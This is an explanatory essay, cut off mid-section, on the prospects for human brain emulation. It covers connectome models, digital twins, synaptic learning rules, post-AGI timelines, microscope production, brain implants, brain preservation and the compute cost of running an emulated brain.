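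Other demonstrations added a trainable program that turned the connectome's activity into game controls, or adjusted the connections themselves until the fly played well. A flexible enough program can learn to play from almost any input, including a scrambled one. A simple test would be to shuffle the connectome at random and repeat the training. If the shuffled version scores as well as the original, the fly's wiring did not contribute to the performance.

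Mineault still welcomes the demonstrations because they can interest people in the science, and thinks some of the experiments could lead to real results. Because the map now includes the nerve cord, researchers can try to run signals from the senses to the motor neurons without inventing the connection between brain and body. Mineault calls getting that full loop to work in an intact connectome a "research-grade problem".

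### The mouse, and models that learn from recordings

For the mouse, the best evidence comes from MICrONS, because its activity and wiring data come from the same cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*, one team recorded the neurons while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips. Another team then cut the same block into more than 25,000 slices and imaged them.

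A modeller can use such data to test whether two neurons with similar wiring also respond to similar images. Simulating the block as a working piece of brain is harder, because many of its inputs come from cells outside it. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that align wiring and activity in one animal exceptionally rare, and consider them essential for learning to infer function from structure.

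Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, used the recordings differently. His team trained an artificial neural network to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex from the film the mouse was watching. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* compares this to training a language model, with hours of brain recordings in place of text. According to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, the network could then predict how a particular neuron would respond to new films, still images or moving dots.

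Tolias calls the result a digital twin. It is an impressive simulation that predicts the responses of particular cells in a particular mouse. But it isn't an emulation, however well it predicts, because its internal connections don't correspond to the mouse's synapses. It also covers only responses to a few seconds of vision, not what the mouse has learned or will do next.

### Human digital twins

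On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a much larger project of this kind. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are paying for the work. Nine days later, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

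The project combines two kinds of scanner. A powerful magnetic resonance machine locates activity to about a millimetre but is slow, because it detects changes in the blood. A helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. Participants will watch, listen, remember and describe scenes in both scanners. One hope is that the model will predict the effects of deliberately disturbing the brain, so that doctors could work out where to intervene to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one.

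Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model matching both kinds of recording and people's behaviour might reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can. The team plans to test the model on tasks and datasets left out of training, and to compare it with simpler models. This could work for patterns that most brains share, because data from many people would help fill in what one scan misses.

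The plan is unlikely to recover one person's wiring. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains an average of about 70,000 neurons and 140 million synapses. The plan allows about 140 hours of imaging per person. Even if all of that were magnetic resonance imaging, with one reading a second from every cubic millimetre, it would produce about 600 billion numbers, or one for every 280 synapses. Neighbouring readings also resemble each other, so many of those numbers would be nearly redundant, and a vast number of different wiring diagrams would fit the data.

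This kind of digital twin could still help predict how strongly a person's visual areas respond to faces, or whether a patient would respond to a treatment. It could not be relied on to reproduce a childhood memory that never affected the recordings, though a model built from the same person's synapses might contain that memory. However, the Stanford project's recordings don't require destroying the brain, so participants can return for further sessions.

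The term "digital twin" causes confusion because others use it for something much more ambitious. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) defines it as a recreation of one particular brain that can still learn and adapt like the original. That would be an individual emulation with working learning rules, which the Stanford plan would not produce.

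More data improves fitted models, but possibly not fast enough. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the animals' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error of their best-scaling model by a factor of about 1.57. By extrapolation, predicting roughly two minutes would take about 8,400 worms. If the activity is chaotic, or depends on things the recordings miss, even that many worms might not be enough.

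In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain responses, and others, including Neuralink, have released or begun building similar models. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models explain anything. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a published exchange between Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton on whether accurate prediction leads to understanding, and whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body. For emulation, it matters more whether a model stays accurate outside its training data. It should if it captures the right causes, but it may fail without warning if it has only learned the usual results.

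### How synapses change

Nearly all the models described so far leave out long-term learning. A brain has no separate training phase, and its synapses change while it works, through several processes that run at different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages rise and fall, and neurons fire | Well: the basic equations are decades old |
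| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse that has just been active briefly becomes stronger or weaker | Fairly well: standard equations exist |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for much longer | Partly: rules fit laboratory experiments but may fail in natural conditions |
| Days to weeks | New synapses form and old ones disappear | Poorly |

The changes in the first two rows fade within seconds. A frozen emulation can include both, so it could keep the start of a sentence in mind until it heard the end. To remember the sentence the next day, it would need the changes in the lower two rows. A language model with fixed weights avoids part of this problem because, unlike a brain, it has a transcript of its conversation to reread.

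A widely used rule for the third row depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens:

Δ*w* = *A* · e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the sender fires first

Δ*w* = −*A* · e^(−Δ*t*/τ) if the receiver fires first

Here Δ*w* is the change in strength, Δ*t* is the gap between the two spikes, *A* is the largest possible change, and τ is a time constant, different from the one for voltage. With *A* at 1% and τ at 20 milliseconds, the synapse strengthens by about 0.6% if the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver. Sixty such pairings strengthen it by a little over a third.

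Rules like this one come from experiments in which researchers stimulate cells in regular patterns. Nobody knows whether the rules hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. Real synapses also respond to hormones, sleep, stress and the production of new proteins, none of which appears in the equation. The rules are hard to check because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers can examine each synapse only once.

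Small errors in a learning rule can accumulate. Suppose a synapse is active once a second and the rule makes it 0.001% too strong each time. After a day, or 86,400 activations, the synapse is more than twice as strong as it should be. Brains have mechanisms that pull runaway synapses back towards normal. An emulation would need to include those mechanisms too, and their rules would also contain errors.

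The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI argues that getting these slow rules slightly wrong would change a person about as much as long-term drug use does. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, a common genetic variant affects thinking, and lack of sleep impairs memory. The memo describes the fast dynamics as robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. But its examples also include benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair memory and act directly on fast inhibitory signals. The division is therefore less clean than the memo suggests, and errors in the fast dynamics, supposedly the easy part of the model, could also alter memory and character.

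### The cost of finding the learning rules

To learn the rules by experiment, researchers would need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, changes after a known input. The memo describes a hypothetical setup for growing human neurons from stem cells in small wells. A robot would stimulate the cells in a well, wait for a set time and preserve them, and a microscope would then read out the molecules at their synapses. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100. Because the process kills the cells, tracking a change at ten points in time would take ten separate measurements.

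The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but it leaves open which number is closer to the truth. The answer depends on how many factors researchers have to test. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, ten waiting times and ten chemical conditions. That makes 1,000 combinations for each type and a million in all. Every further factor with ten settings multiplies the total by ten.

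| Measurements | Factors tested for each of 1,000 neuron types | The memo's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 4 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 5 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 7 | $0.5–1 trillion |

A well-designed programme could greatly reduce the number of combinations to test by choosing the most informative experiments and assuming that similar cells follow similar rules. But the human brain may have more cell types than the 100 to 1,000 assumed in the memo. The male fly map lists 11,710. Fly researchers define types by shape and wiring as well as chemistry, so many of the fly's types may share the same learning rules. Researchers would also need experiments to find out how many do.

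Nobody has tried to find the complete set of rules for even one type of neuron, so past work offers little guidance on how many measurements that would take. Researchers derived the classic timing curve for one kind of synapse from about a hundred recordings, and fitted detailed models of single chemical pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements. Cells in a dish lack most of their normal neighbours, so even a hundred million measurements of them might describe their behaviour in the dish better than their behaviour in the brain.

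Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace some experiments. Researchers can measure how quickly two molecules bind without understanding the whole cell, so this avoids the circularity of simulating a brain to learn how brains work. The main obstacle is cost. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues used about 2,400 processor-hours to simulate ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps where many synapses form. The memo estimates that a simulation long and complete enough to study learning would cost between $20,000 and $2 million.

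Each simulation would record every molecule at every moment, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than physical experiments. At present, simulation would still usually cost more. But AI could plausibly make the software thousands of times more efficient, and it cannot cut the price of growing cells by as much.

Most of this would be a one-time expense. People differ mainly in their wiring, so a good set of rules should work for everyone, with modest adjustments for their genes. A frozen emulation would not need the rules at all, so the first human brain model will probably be frozen.

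### Testing whether a copy is faithful

Modellers can start by testing whether a model predicts brain activity that was kept out of its training. Researchers already have a shared test of this kind for larval zebrafish, whose brains contain about 100,000 neurons, and can record about 80% of the brain at once. But many different models can fit a passive recording, so disturbing the brain reveals more. If silencing one neuron stops a fish from turning, silencing the same neuron in the model should stop the virtual fish from turning, even though the training data included nothing like that.

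To show that a model copies a particular animal, researchers need something that distinguishes that animal from others of its species. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. An experimenter could record these habits, scan the flies and check whether each emulation behaves more like its own original than like the other flies.

A stricter version of the test would check for specific memories, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's example of a trained snail. Suppose researchers teach ten mice to choose one of ten doors, with a different door for each mouse, and then scan and emulate them. Emulations without the memories would choose correctly about one time in ten, and all ten would succeed by luck only once in ten billion attempts. A frozen emulation could pass, because the test requires only old memories. Teaching the emulated mice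 to choose a new door would show whether the learning rules work.

Relatives could test an emulation of a person by asking it about private events that the modellers had never heard of. The modellers would have to keep the person's diaries, messages and recordings out of the model, since a good imitation built from them could also pass. People's behaviour varies from day to day, so a reasonable standard is that the emulation should differ from the person no more than the person differed from themselves on another day. Researchers would have to measure this variation before the scan, because the scan would destroy the original brain.

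Long-term character is the hardest thing to check. Honesty under pressure or loyalty to a friend may show only over years, and a living person would also change in that time, depending on what happened to them. If an emulated woman becomes colder and more suspicious after five years, the cause could be a faulty learning rule or a normal reaction to being an emulation. Comparing her with the original, even if the original is still alive, can't settle which it is, because the two would have had different experiences.

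Short trials would also miss slow failures. If one emulation in twenty became seriously unstable each year, a month-long test of ten emulations would have only about a 4% chance of detecting a case. Researchers could instead compare how quickly a large group of emulations and a large group of ordinary people change, but everyone in the first group would have to undergo a fatal scan before the results were known. Emulated mice could reveal many of the more obvious faults, since a laboratory mouse lives for only about two years. But tests on mice couldn't show whether an emulated person would keep promises or retain political convictions, so those would remain untested until the first people were emulated.

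## The steps from automated research to a human emulation

Even if AI could do all the thinking in emulation research starting today, laboratories would still have to grow cells, test models on animals and scan a human brain. The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI includes a schedule for this physical work.

The memo's first stage is finding the learning rules. Each batch of lab-grown human neurons takes one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. If molecular simulations could replace most experiments, two batches might be enough, one to find the rules and one to check them, and the stage would take three to six months. Otherwise it would need three or four batches and take six to twelve months.

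The next step would be to emulate a mouse brain. A team would scan the brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the original animal's, probably correcting the method once or twice. The memo allows two to four months for this, and another two to four to prepare, image and trace a human brain.

The three stages happen one after another, because a mouse emulation needs at least provisional learning rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on a mouse. Together they take 7 to 20 months.

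The memo gives several estimates of the total time. A very optimistic one is about six months, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. Another is at least about a year, and the summary puts emulation "several years after AGI, but probably not several months after". The listed stages support a delay of about a year or somewhat more. A delay of several years would have to include setbacks and extra steps that the memo mentions without estimating, such as repeated failures and tests on other species.

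### Building the microscopes

The human scan is the least realistic part of the schedule. Even with faster optics, which nobody has demonstrated at the necessary resolution, it would take 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in four months would take 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two would take 96,000. At the memo's component prices of $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, these would cost $2.4–9.6 billion, which roughly fits the $10 billion budget. But manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year.

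The memo assumes that factories can build the microscopes while biologists are still working on the learning rules. The microscopes are fairly simple, and the memo estimates that 500 workers could assemble 16,000 in a year. The supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages is a tighter limit than assembly labor. If production started at 300 microscopes a year and doubled every three months, which would be extraordinarily fast for precision equipment, making 48,000 would take about 26 months. Doubling every six months would stretch that to nearly four years.

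Ordering fewer microscopes wouldn't help much. On the faster of these two paths, 16,000 of them would be ready after 22 months, but the scan would then take a year instead of four months.

Manufacturing could therefore take longer than the biology. It might go faster if companies that already make cameras and lasers in bulk switched to microscope parts, or if robots had already expanded industry as they do in *AI 2027*. In the second case, emulation would have to come after the robots had expanded industry.

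Ordering the microscopes early is also risky. If the mouse work showed that a scan needed finer resolution, tens of thousands of new instruments might be unsuitable. If the scan instead needed extra rounds of staining, that would be easier to handle, because the same microscopes could do the work, only more slowly.

The mouse stage doesn't have this problem. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so 80 microscopes with the faster optics could image it in a month. Nearly a thousand electron microscopes would be needed to do the same job in the same time. Staining a whole mouse brain had also been a serious obstacle to scanning it with electrons, but *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* describes a 12-step method that carries the heavy metal osmium through the entire brain while preserving its fine structure.

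### Failures, monkeys and volunteers

According to the memo, researchers will probably need one or two rounds of correction on mice. If each attempt takes three months and has an even chance of success, they will need two attempts and six months on average. If the chance is only one in four, they will need an average of four attempts and a year. Later attempts may go better because the team learns from its mistakes, but the first complete mouse emulation would combine many methods that nobody has used together.

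A cautious team would also emulate a monkey. Its cortex is much more like a human's than a mouse's is, so it could reveal problems that a mouse would not. A macaque's brain has roughly a thirteenth of the volume of a human's, so scanning it would take about 1,200 microscope-years, or three months with 5,000 microscopes. Training the animal and testing its emulation would add time. Many people would object to destroying monkeys' brains for this purpose.

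The human scan needs a volunteer who is willing to die, or who has already died in suitable conditions. By April 2026, 14 US jurisdictions had authorised medical aid in dying, most recently New York, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026). These laws let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients, but they don't let surgeons start preserving a living patient's brain under anaesthetic, as researchers do with animals. The patient has to swallow the drug, and the surgeons have to wait until the patient is declared legally dead.

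The first human subjects will therefore probably be terminally ill. Illness can damage the brain, so a poor result might come from the disease, the scan or the model. Allowing healthy volunteers would require a large change in the law. New York's much more modest law took a decade to pass, and better AI would not necessarily make legislators agree sooner.

Consent is also difficult because nobody can reliably tell a volunteer what the outcome will be. The emulation might be confused or in distress, and if its memory were faulty, it might not remember agreeing to the procedure. Carboncopies is developing an ethics framework that covers informed consent, fair access and researchers' continuing responsibilities. The framework could help a review board, but it can't remove the uncertainty about what the first emulation will experience.

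### Three possible schedules

The table adds these delays to the memo's stages. The numbers of attempts and the legal delay are guesses.

| Stage | Optimistic | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Mouse | 4 months, two attempts | 9 months, three attempts | 24 months, eight attempts |
| Monkey | Skipped | 6 months | 18 months |
| Extra wait for microscopes | 5 months | None | None |
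| Extra wait for legal approval | None | None | 12 months |
| Human | 4 months, one scan | 12 months, two scans and corrections | 24 months, two slower scans |
| Total | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 3 months | 9 years 6 months |
| Date, if the work began in December 2026 | April 2028 | March 2030 | June 2036 |

The optimistic case requires factories to deliver 48,000 microscopes within a year. In the middle case, production doubles every three months and the microscopes are ready about when the monkey work ends. In the slow case, rules found in cultured cells don't hold in a whole brain, so researchers must work them out again in living animals. They also have only 16,000 microscopes, so each human scan takes a year.

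The middle case fits the memo's phrase "several years" better than the memo's own stages do. If research runs ten times faster, the neuroscientists' median forecast implies a delay of just under ten years, which is close to the slow case. All three cases assume that money, robots and laboratories are available from the start. They end with the first working emulation, and checking whether its character stays stable would take years more.

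### What AI could shorten

AI would help most with work already done on computers. At today's rates, tracing and proofreading would cost more than the imaging, but the memo predicts that AI would make them almost free. AI could also choose more informative experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed.

Better simulations would shorten the first stage but not remove it, because according to the memo, researchers would probably still need at least one batch of real neurons.

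Robots could do most of the tissue handling. The memo's one-year scan needs 1,000 to 2,000 workers to prepare tissue, so a scan lasting two to four months would need 3,000 to 12,000, or enough robots to replace them. The memo suggests that the robots would cost billions of dollars, about as much as the workers, so their main advantage would be that a company could build them faster than it could train workers.

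Robots can't make a gel set faster. Each block of tissue spends about 12 hours in its first gel, four hours in chemicals that soften it, two hours expanding and another 12 hours in a second gel. Each round of staining adds four hours. These waits matter little when thousands of blocks are processed at once, but together with fixation and imaging they mean that scanning a brain takes more than a few days.

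Good design can avoid some physical waits. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, used medical scans to watch an antifreeze solution soak into whole human brains, which took about nine months. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a piece a hundred times thinner would take less than an hour. AI can't speed up diffusion, but a team can avoid most of the wait by cutting the brain into thin pieces first.

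Laboratories could also avoid more of the wait for neurons to mature than the memo suggests. A laboratory could start a new batch every week and, after the first few months, always have mature cells ready. It would face the full wait again only when following up a result required a new kind of cell, such as neurons with an altered gene. Laboratories could sometimes use healthy brain tissue that surgeons remove to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. Its neurons are already mature, but the supply is small and slices survive only for weeks.

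The experiments are harder to shorten, because synapses change slowly, a mouse needs time to learn a task, and a person needs time to decide whether to volunteer for an experiment that would kill them.

### Whether early spending would help

The memo's author argues that funding the slow work before AGI would save very little time afterwards, because AI would quickly redo or surpass most of the research. Few people are working on the learning rules, and the author doubts that anyone could make much progress on them without AI already close to AGI. A mouse connectome finished early might also be useless if the scan missed an important molecule.

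The field is also too small to absorb much money quickly. Its dedicated funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times that, but new laboratories take years to hire and train staff.

The memo estimates how much time all the work done before AGI would save, then attributes part of that saving to an extra $100 million, in proportion to its share of total spending.

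| Years until AGI | Other spending by then | Saved by the whole field | Saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 2 weeks | 8 days |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 month | 9 days |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 months | 9 days |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 months | 3 days |

If AGI is far away, the field has more time to produce useful results, but $100 million is a smaller share of its budget. These two effects roughly cancel in every row but the last. In the memo, the estimated effect of a $1 billion programme is only about two weeks.

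The figures for the whole field are guesses that assume the learning rules are the slowest step. If microscopes were the slowest step, early spending could save much more time. If manufacturers could already make 3,000 suitable microscopes a year instead of 300, and output still doubled every three months, they would finish 48,000 in about 16 months instead of 26. That ten-month saving is 20 times the memo's estimate for a billion dollars, but the project would gain all ten months only if the biological work also finished within those 16 months. In the middling schedule it would gain none, because the animal tests take 27 months. Someone would also have to fund the extra capacity, and 3,000 microscopes a year at $200,000 each would cost $600 million a year.

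A much cheaper project would test whether LICONN works with the faster optics. A clear result would let a later programme choose which microscope to build, although AI might settle the question within weeks.

Early work is most valuable on steps that more capable AI can't speed up. For example, researchers would need records of a person's normal variation to judge an emulation, and ten years of records take ten years to collect. Changes in the law may take just as long.

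Shared tests for brain models might also help. Carboncopies is building a Brain Emulation Challenge, which generates artificial brains for researchers to reconstruct from simulated scan data. Because the workings of these brains are fully known, the test can show exactly where a method fails. AI could probably create similar tests quickly, so the memo's argument applies well here.

Early spending could save more time if the slow schedule is right. Removing 5% of a nine-and-a-half-year delay would bring emulation forward by nearly six months. The memo's conclusion is therefore most convincing if its fairly short schedule is right.

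### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and turn it into commands for a computer, are already in human trials. Their software only has to learn which patterns of activity go with which intended movements, so the devices don't need a connectome or a model of the whole brain.

The best-known developer is Elon Musk's company Neuralink, whose implant records from the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Neuralink first implanted a person in January 2024. By September 2025, twelve people had the device and had used it for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, according to heise online's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink*. They used it for an average of seven and a half hours a day, so they evidently find it useful.

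Neuralink's trials have grown since then. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that surgeons in London operated on seven people between October and December 2025. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports 21 people enrolled worldwide in January 2026, and Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* reports 26 implanted patients by June. Participants with paralysis use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms. In a separate trial called VOICE, researchers are trying to decode the words that people with severe speech impairments intend to say.

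The implants carry little information compared with the brain. Basenor gives a maximum of 3,072 electrodes, but the first participants' implants had 1,024, or one for every 84 million neurons. If the device reads each electrode 20,000 times a second at ten bits a reading, it collects about 200 million bits a second. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first participant had controlled a cursor at only 8 bits a second, equivalent to picking one of 256 equally likely options every second. Its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Speech carries a few tens of bits a second, so a device that decoded words well could be several times faster than a cursor.

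For someone who can't move or speak, even 8 bits a second can restore a great deal of independence. A healthy office worker would gain much less. If typing and clicking take up a fifth of the working day, an implant that made them instant would raise output by at most 25%, because the worker spends the rest of the day reading, thinking and talking. An AI assistant can already save much of that typing without surgery.

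Sending information into the brain might achieve more, but it is harder. A camera-driven implant could restore some vision by stimulating the visual cortex. Nobody knows how to write a skill or a body of knowledge into the brain. Doing so would presumably require changing very many synapses in the right way.

Surgery and clinical trials limit how quickly the technology can spread. Surgeons have to open the skull, which risks bleeding and infection. Another company, Synchron, avoids opening the skull by threading electrodes through a blood vessel, but records a coarser signal. In November 2025 Neuralink's work was still an early feasibility study, according to Contrary Research, and a larger pivotal trial has to follow before US regulators can approve the device. A trial must last at least as long as it follows each patient, so detecting faults that appear after five years takes at least five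 years. Healthy people would also get no medical benefit to offset the risk.

Musk has announced plans for high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery. If one surgical robot could do four operations a day, a thousand of them could treat a million people a year. But going from 26 people with implants to a million would take about 15 doublings. Even at one doubling every nine months, roughly the pace between September 2025 and June 2026, that would take more than 11 years. Implants are therefore unlikely to bring rapid economic change before AI does. Emulation researchers could use the implants' recordings from living human brains, but those would cover only a tiny sample of the neurons an emulation needs to model.

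### Preserving brains until emulation is possible

Brain preservation would let people who die before emulation exists be emulated later. The older approach is cryonics, which stores bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope of future revival. Ice crystals would tear cells apart, so cryonics organisations first fill the blood vessels with cryoprotectants, which act as antifreeze. With enough cryoprotectant and fast enough cooling, tissue vitrifies, meaning it hardens like glass without forming ice.

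Concentrated cryoprotectants draw water out of the brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes tissue from a cryonics patient whose brain had lacked oxygen for two days before death. After treatment, the tissue was severely shrunken, though some synapses and membranes were still visible. Such shrinkage makes it hard to tell whether anyone could still trace the wiring.

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation chemically fixes the brain before adding cryoprotectant. Technicians wash out the blood and pump in an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins together and holds the cells in shape. They can then add cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid crushing the tissue, and cool the brain for storage. Fixation is toxic and stops all biological activity, so no existing technology could bring the tissue back to life, but emulation needs only its structure.

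Aurelia Song published the method in 2015 and later founded Nectome, a company that sells preservation. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), Song describes how the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth tested whether it qualified for a $100,000 prize. Hayworth watched Song preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, kept the samples sealed whenever they were out of his sight, and imaged randomly chosen pieces at 8 and 16 nanometres. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the method had won. This is good evidence that the wiring survives, although they checked only samples and nobody has traced a whole preserved brain.

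Those animals were under anaesthetic when the procedure began, but for people it has to begin after legal death, when the brain is already deteriorating. Nectome's preprint *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026) tested a modified method on pigs and found that washing out the blood has to start within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. New Scientist's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026) reports clear damage when the team started after about 18 minutes and excellent preservation when it started just under 14. Nectome sets itself a limit of 12 minutes, and Song has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes.

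Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund visited and watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. Song stored half the brain at −32°C and half at 60°C overnight, and Critch chose slices from each with a random number generator. Both halves looked almost equally good under an electron microscope, and Critch judged them traceable after consulting neuroscientists. He then recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

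Nobody has yet published results showing a human brain preserved as well as the pigs' brains. Song's best-preserved human brain came from a man of 46 who donated his body after an assisted death. Song began preserving it about 90 minutes after the man died, and Hayworth didn't think the tissue was traceable. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes another patient, whose body needed an independent doctor's examination and clearance from the police and a prosecutor. The autopsy took place 20 hours after death, and the tissue was full of small holes, though synapses were still recognisable.

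Even perfect preservation would help only if the preserved structure contained the person's memories and character. People can keep their memories after surgery in which doctors cool the body until the brain's activity stops, so long-term memory doesn't depend on uninterrupted brain activity. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the pattern and strength of connections. Yet their median estimate that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode any long-term memories was only 41%. Answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so respondents disagreed more than the median suggests. Two of the survey's three authors work for organisations involved in brain preservation.

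A direct test would be to read a memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer a $100,000 prize for the first demonstration that somebody can decode a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. As of December 2025, nobody had won it.

*Less Dead* (Song, 2026) describes how a client would wait for revival. A terminally ill person would travel to Oregon, spend a few days with family and take a drug prescribed by an independent doctor. OPB's *Oregon's landmark Death with Dignity law now extends to patients* (2023) reports that the state no longer requires such patients to be residents. Nectome would then preserve the whole body and store it at −32°C, which ordinary industrial freezers can reach. Clients could refuse destructive scanning, or allow it only after 1,000 other people had undergone it and been happy with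 the result.

Waiting would also let researchers learn which molecules an emulation needs before they scan the brain, because the method should keep nearly all the brain's proteins in place. But they would have to confirm that they could still expand and stain such heavily linked tissue.

Preserved people can wait for emulation only while somebody maintains the freezers. If an organisation has a 2% chance of failing each year and nobody rescues its clients, a preserved person has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Automated research would therefore improve a preserved person's chances if it brought emulation within a decade or two.

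Nectome hoped to begin preserving people in 2026. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who visited the company, reports in *Nectome* (2026) that early buyers could pay as little as $20,000, a nominal 92% discount that implies a full price of about $250,000. Harms bought two preservations but warns that the business may not succeed. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists worry that combining assisted death with a commercial service could raise problems of consent. A dying person might choose to die earlier in the hope of a revival that may never happen.

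Some researchers would prefer a reversible method. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified mouse brains without chemically fixing them and found that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, briefly recovered some function after rewarming. If this worked for a whole person, that person could wait for a medical cure and would not need emulation. Restoring some function in one brain region is still very far from reviving an animal.

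Preservation couldn't bring rapid change by itself, because preserved people do no work. Few people would be preserved at first. In 2022, 278 people used Oregon's assisted-dying law, about 0.6% of deaths in the state. The same share among the 100 million Americans who live where such laws exist would be roughly 5,000 assisted deaths a year, and most of those people would probably not choose preservation. Preservation's main effect on the emulation schedule would be to make a delay less harmful to those who did choose it.

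## What an emulation would cost to run, compared with AI

The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI estimates that the computer needed to run an emulated human brain would cost about $40,000 an hour at 2026 prices. Most of that would pay for memory to store the synapses, so cheaper arithmetic would lower the cost less than cheaper memory would.

### The arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two models of the human brain. The more detailed one has five-compartment neurons with ion channels, and its synapses change in the short term but not the long term. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times for each second of simulated time. An update takes about eight arithmetic operations for a synapse and 345 for a neuron, so every second the model needs

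170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations = 0.03 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second (FLOP/s), and synapses account for 98% of it.

The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of AI hardware, can do about 67 trillion of these operations a second, so running the model would take 209,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the job to Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built. On a brain simulation, that many chips would manage about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, half of what the model needs. The cluster's theoretical peak is above 10²⁰, but the chips reach it only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do, and the brain's connections are sparse and irregular.

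Reading the data from memory would be an even bigger problem. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes a second. One H100 can read about three terabytes a second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips.

### Waiting for spikes

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so no spike has reached the synapse in more than 99.9% of updates. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last one.

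Suppose a spike leaves a synapse with 60% of its transmitter, and the missing 40% recovers with a time constant τ of half a second. After a time *t*, the fraction available is

*x* = 1 − 0.4 · e^(−*t*/τ)

If the next spike comes one second later, *x* is about 0.95. The computer gets this from one calculation instead of 10,000 small ones.

Including the rest of the bookkeeping, each spike takes about 100 operations per synapse. At one spike a second, simulating a synapse therefore takes 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, and simulating all 170 trillion takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The simulation must still update the neurons at every step, because their voltages change continuously. The total falls 44-fold, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 95% of which are for neurons.

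The real reduction in computing would be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that in dense, busy networks, tracking so many events can cancel much of the gain, and little of the existing software for graphics chips works this way. Learning rules add more arithmetic. The memo allows for both and estimates that an emulation would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 5,000 H100s. That calculation counts the benefit of using less precise numbers twice, so 9,000 is closer to correct. The mistake doesn't affect the price, because storing the synapses takes more than 9,000 chips anyway.

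The choice of neuron model could greatly affect the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 230,000 H100s even with lower-precision arithmetic.

### Memory sets the price
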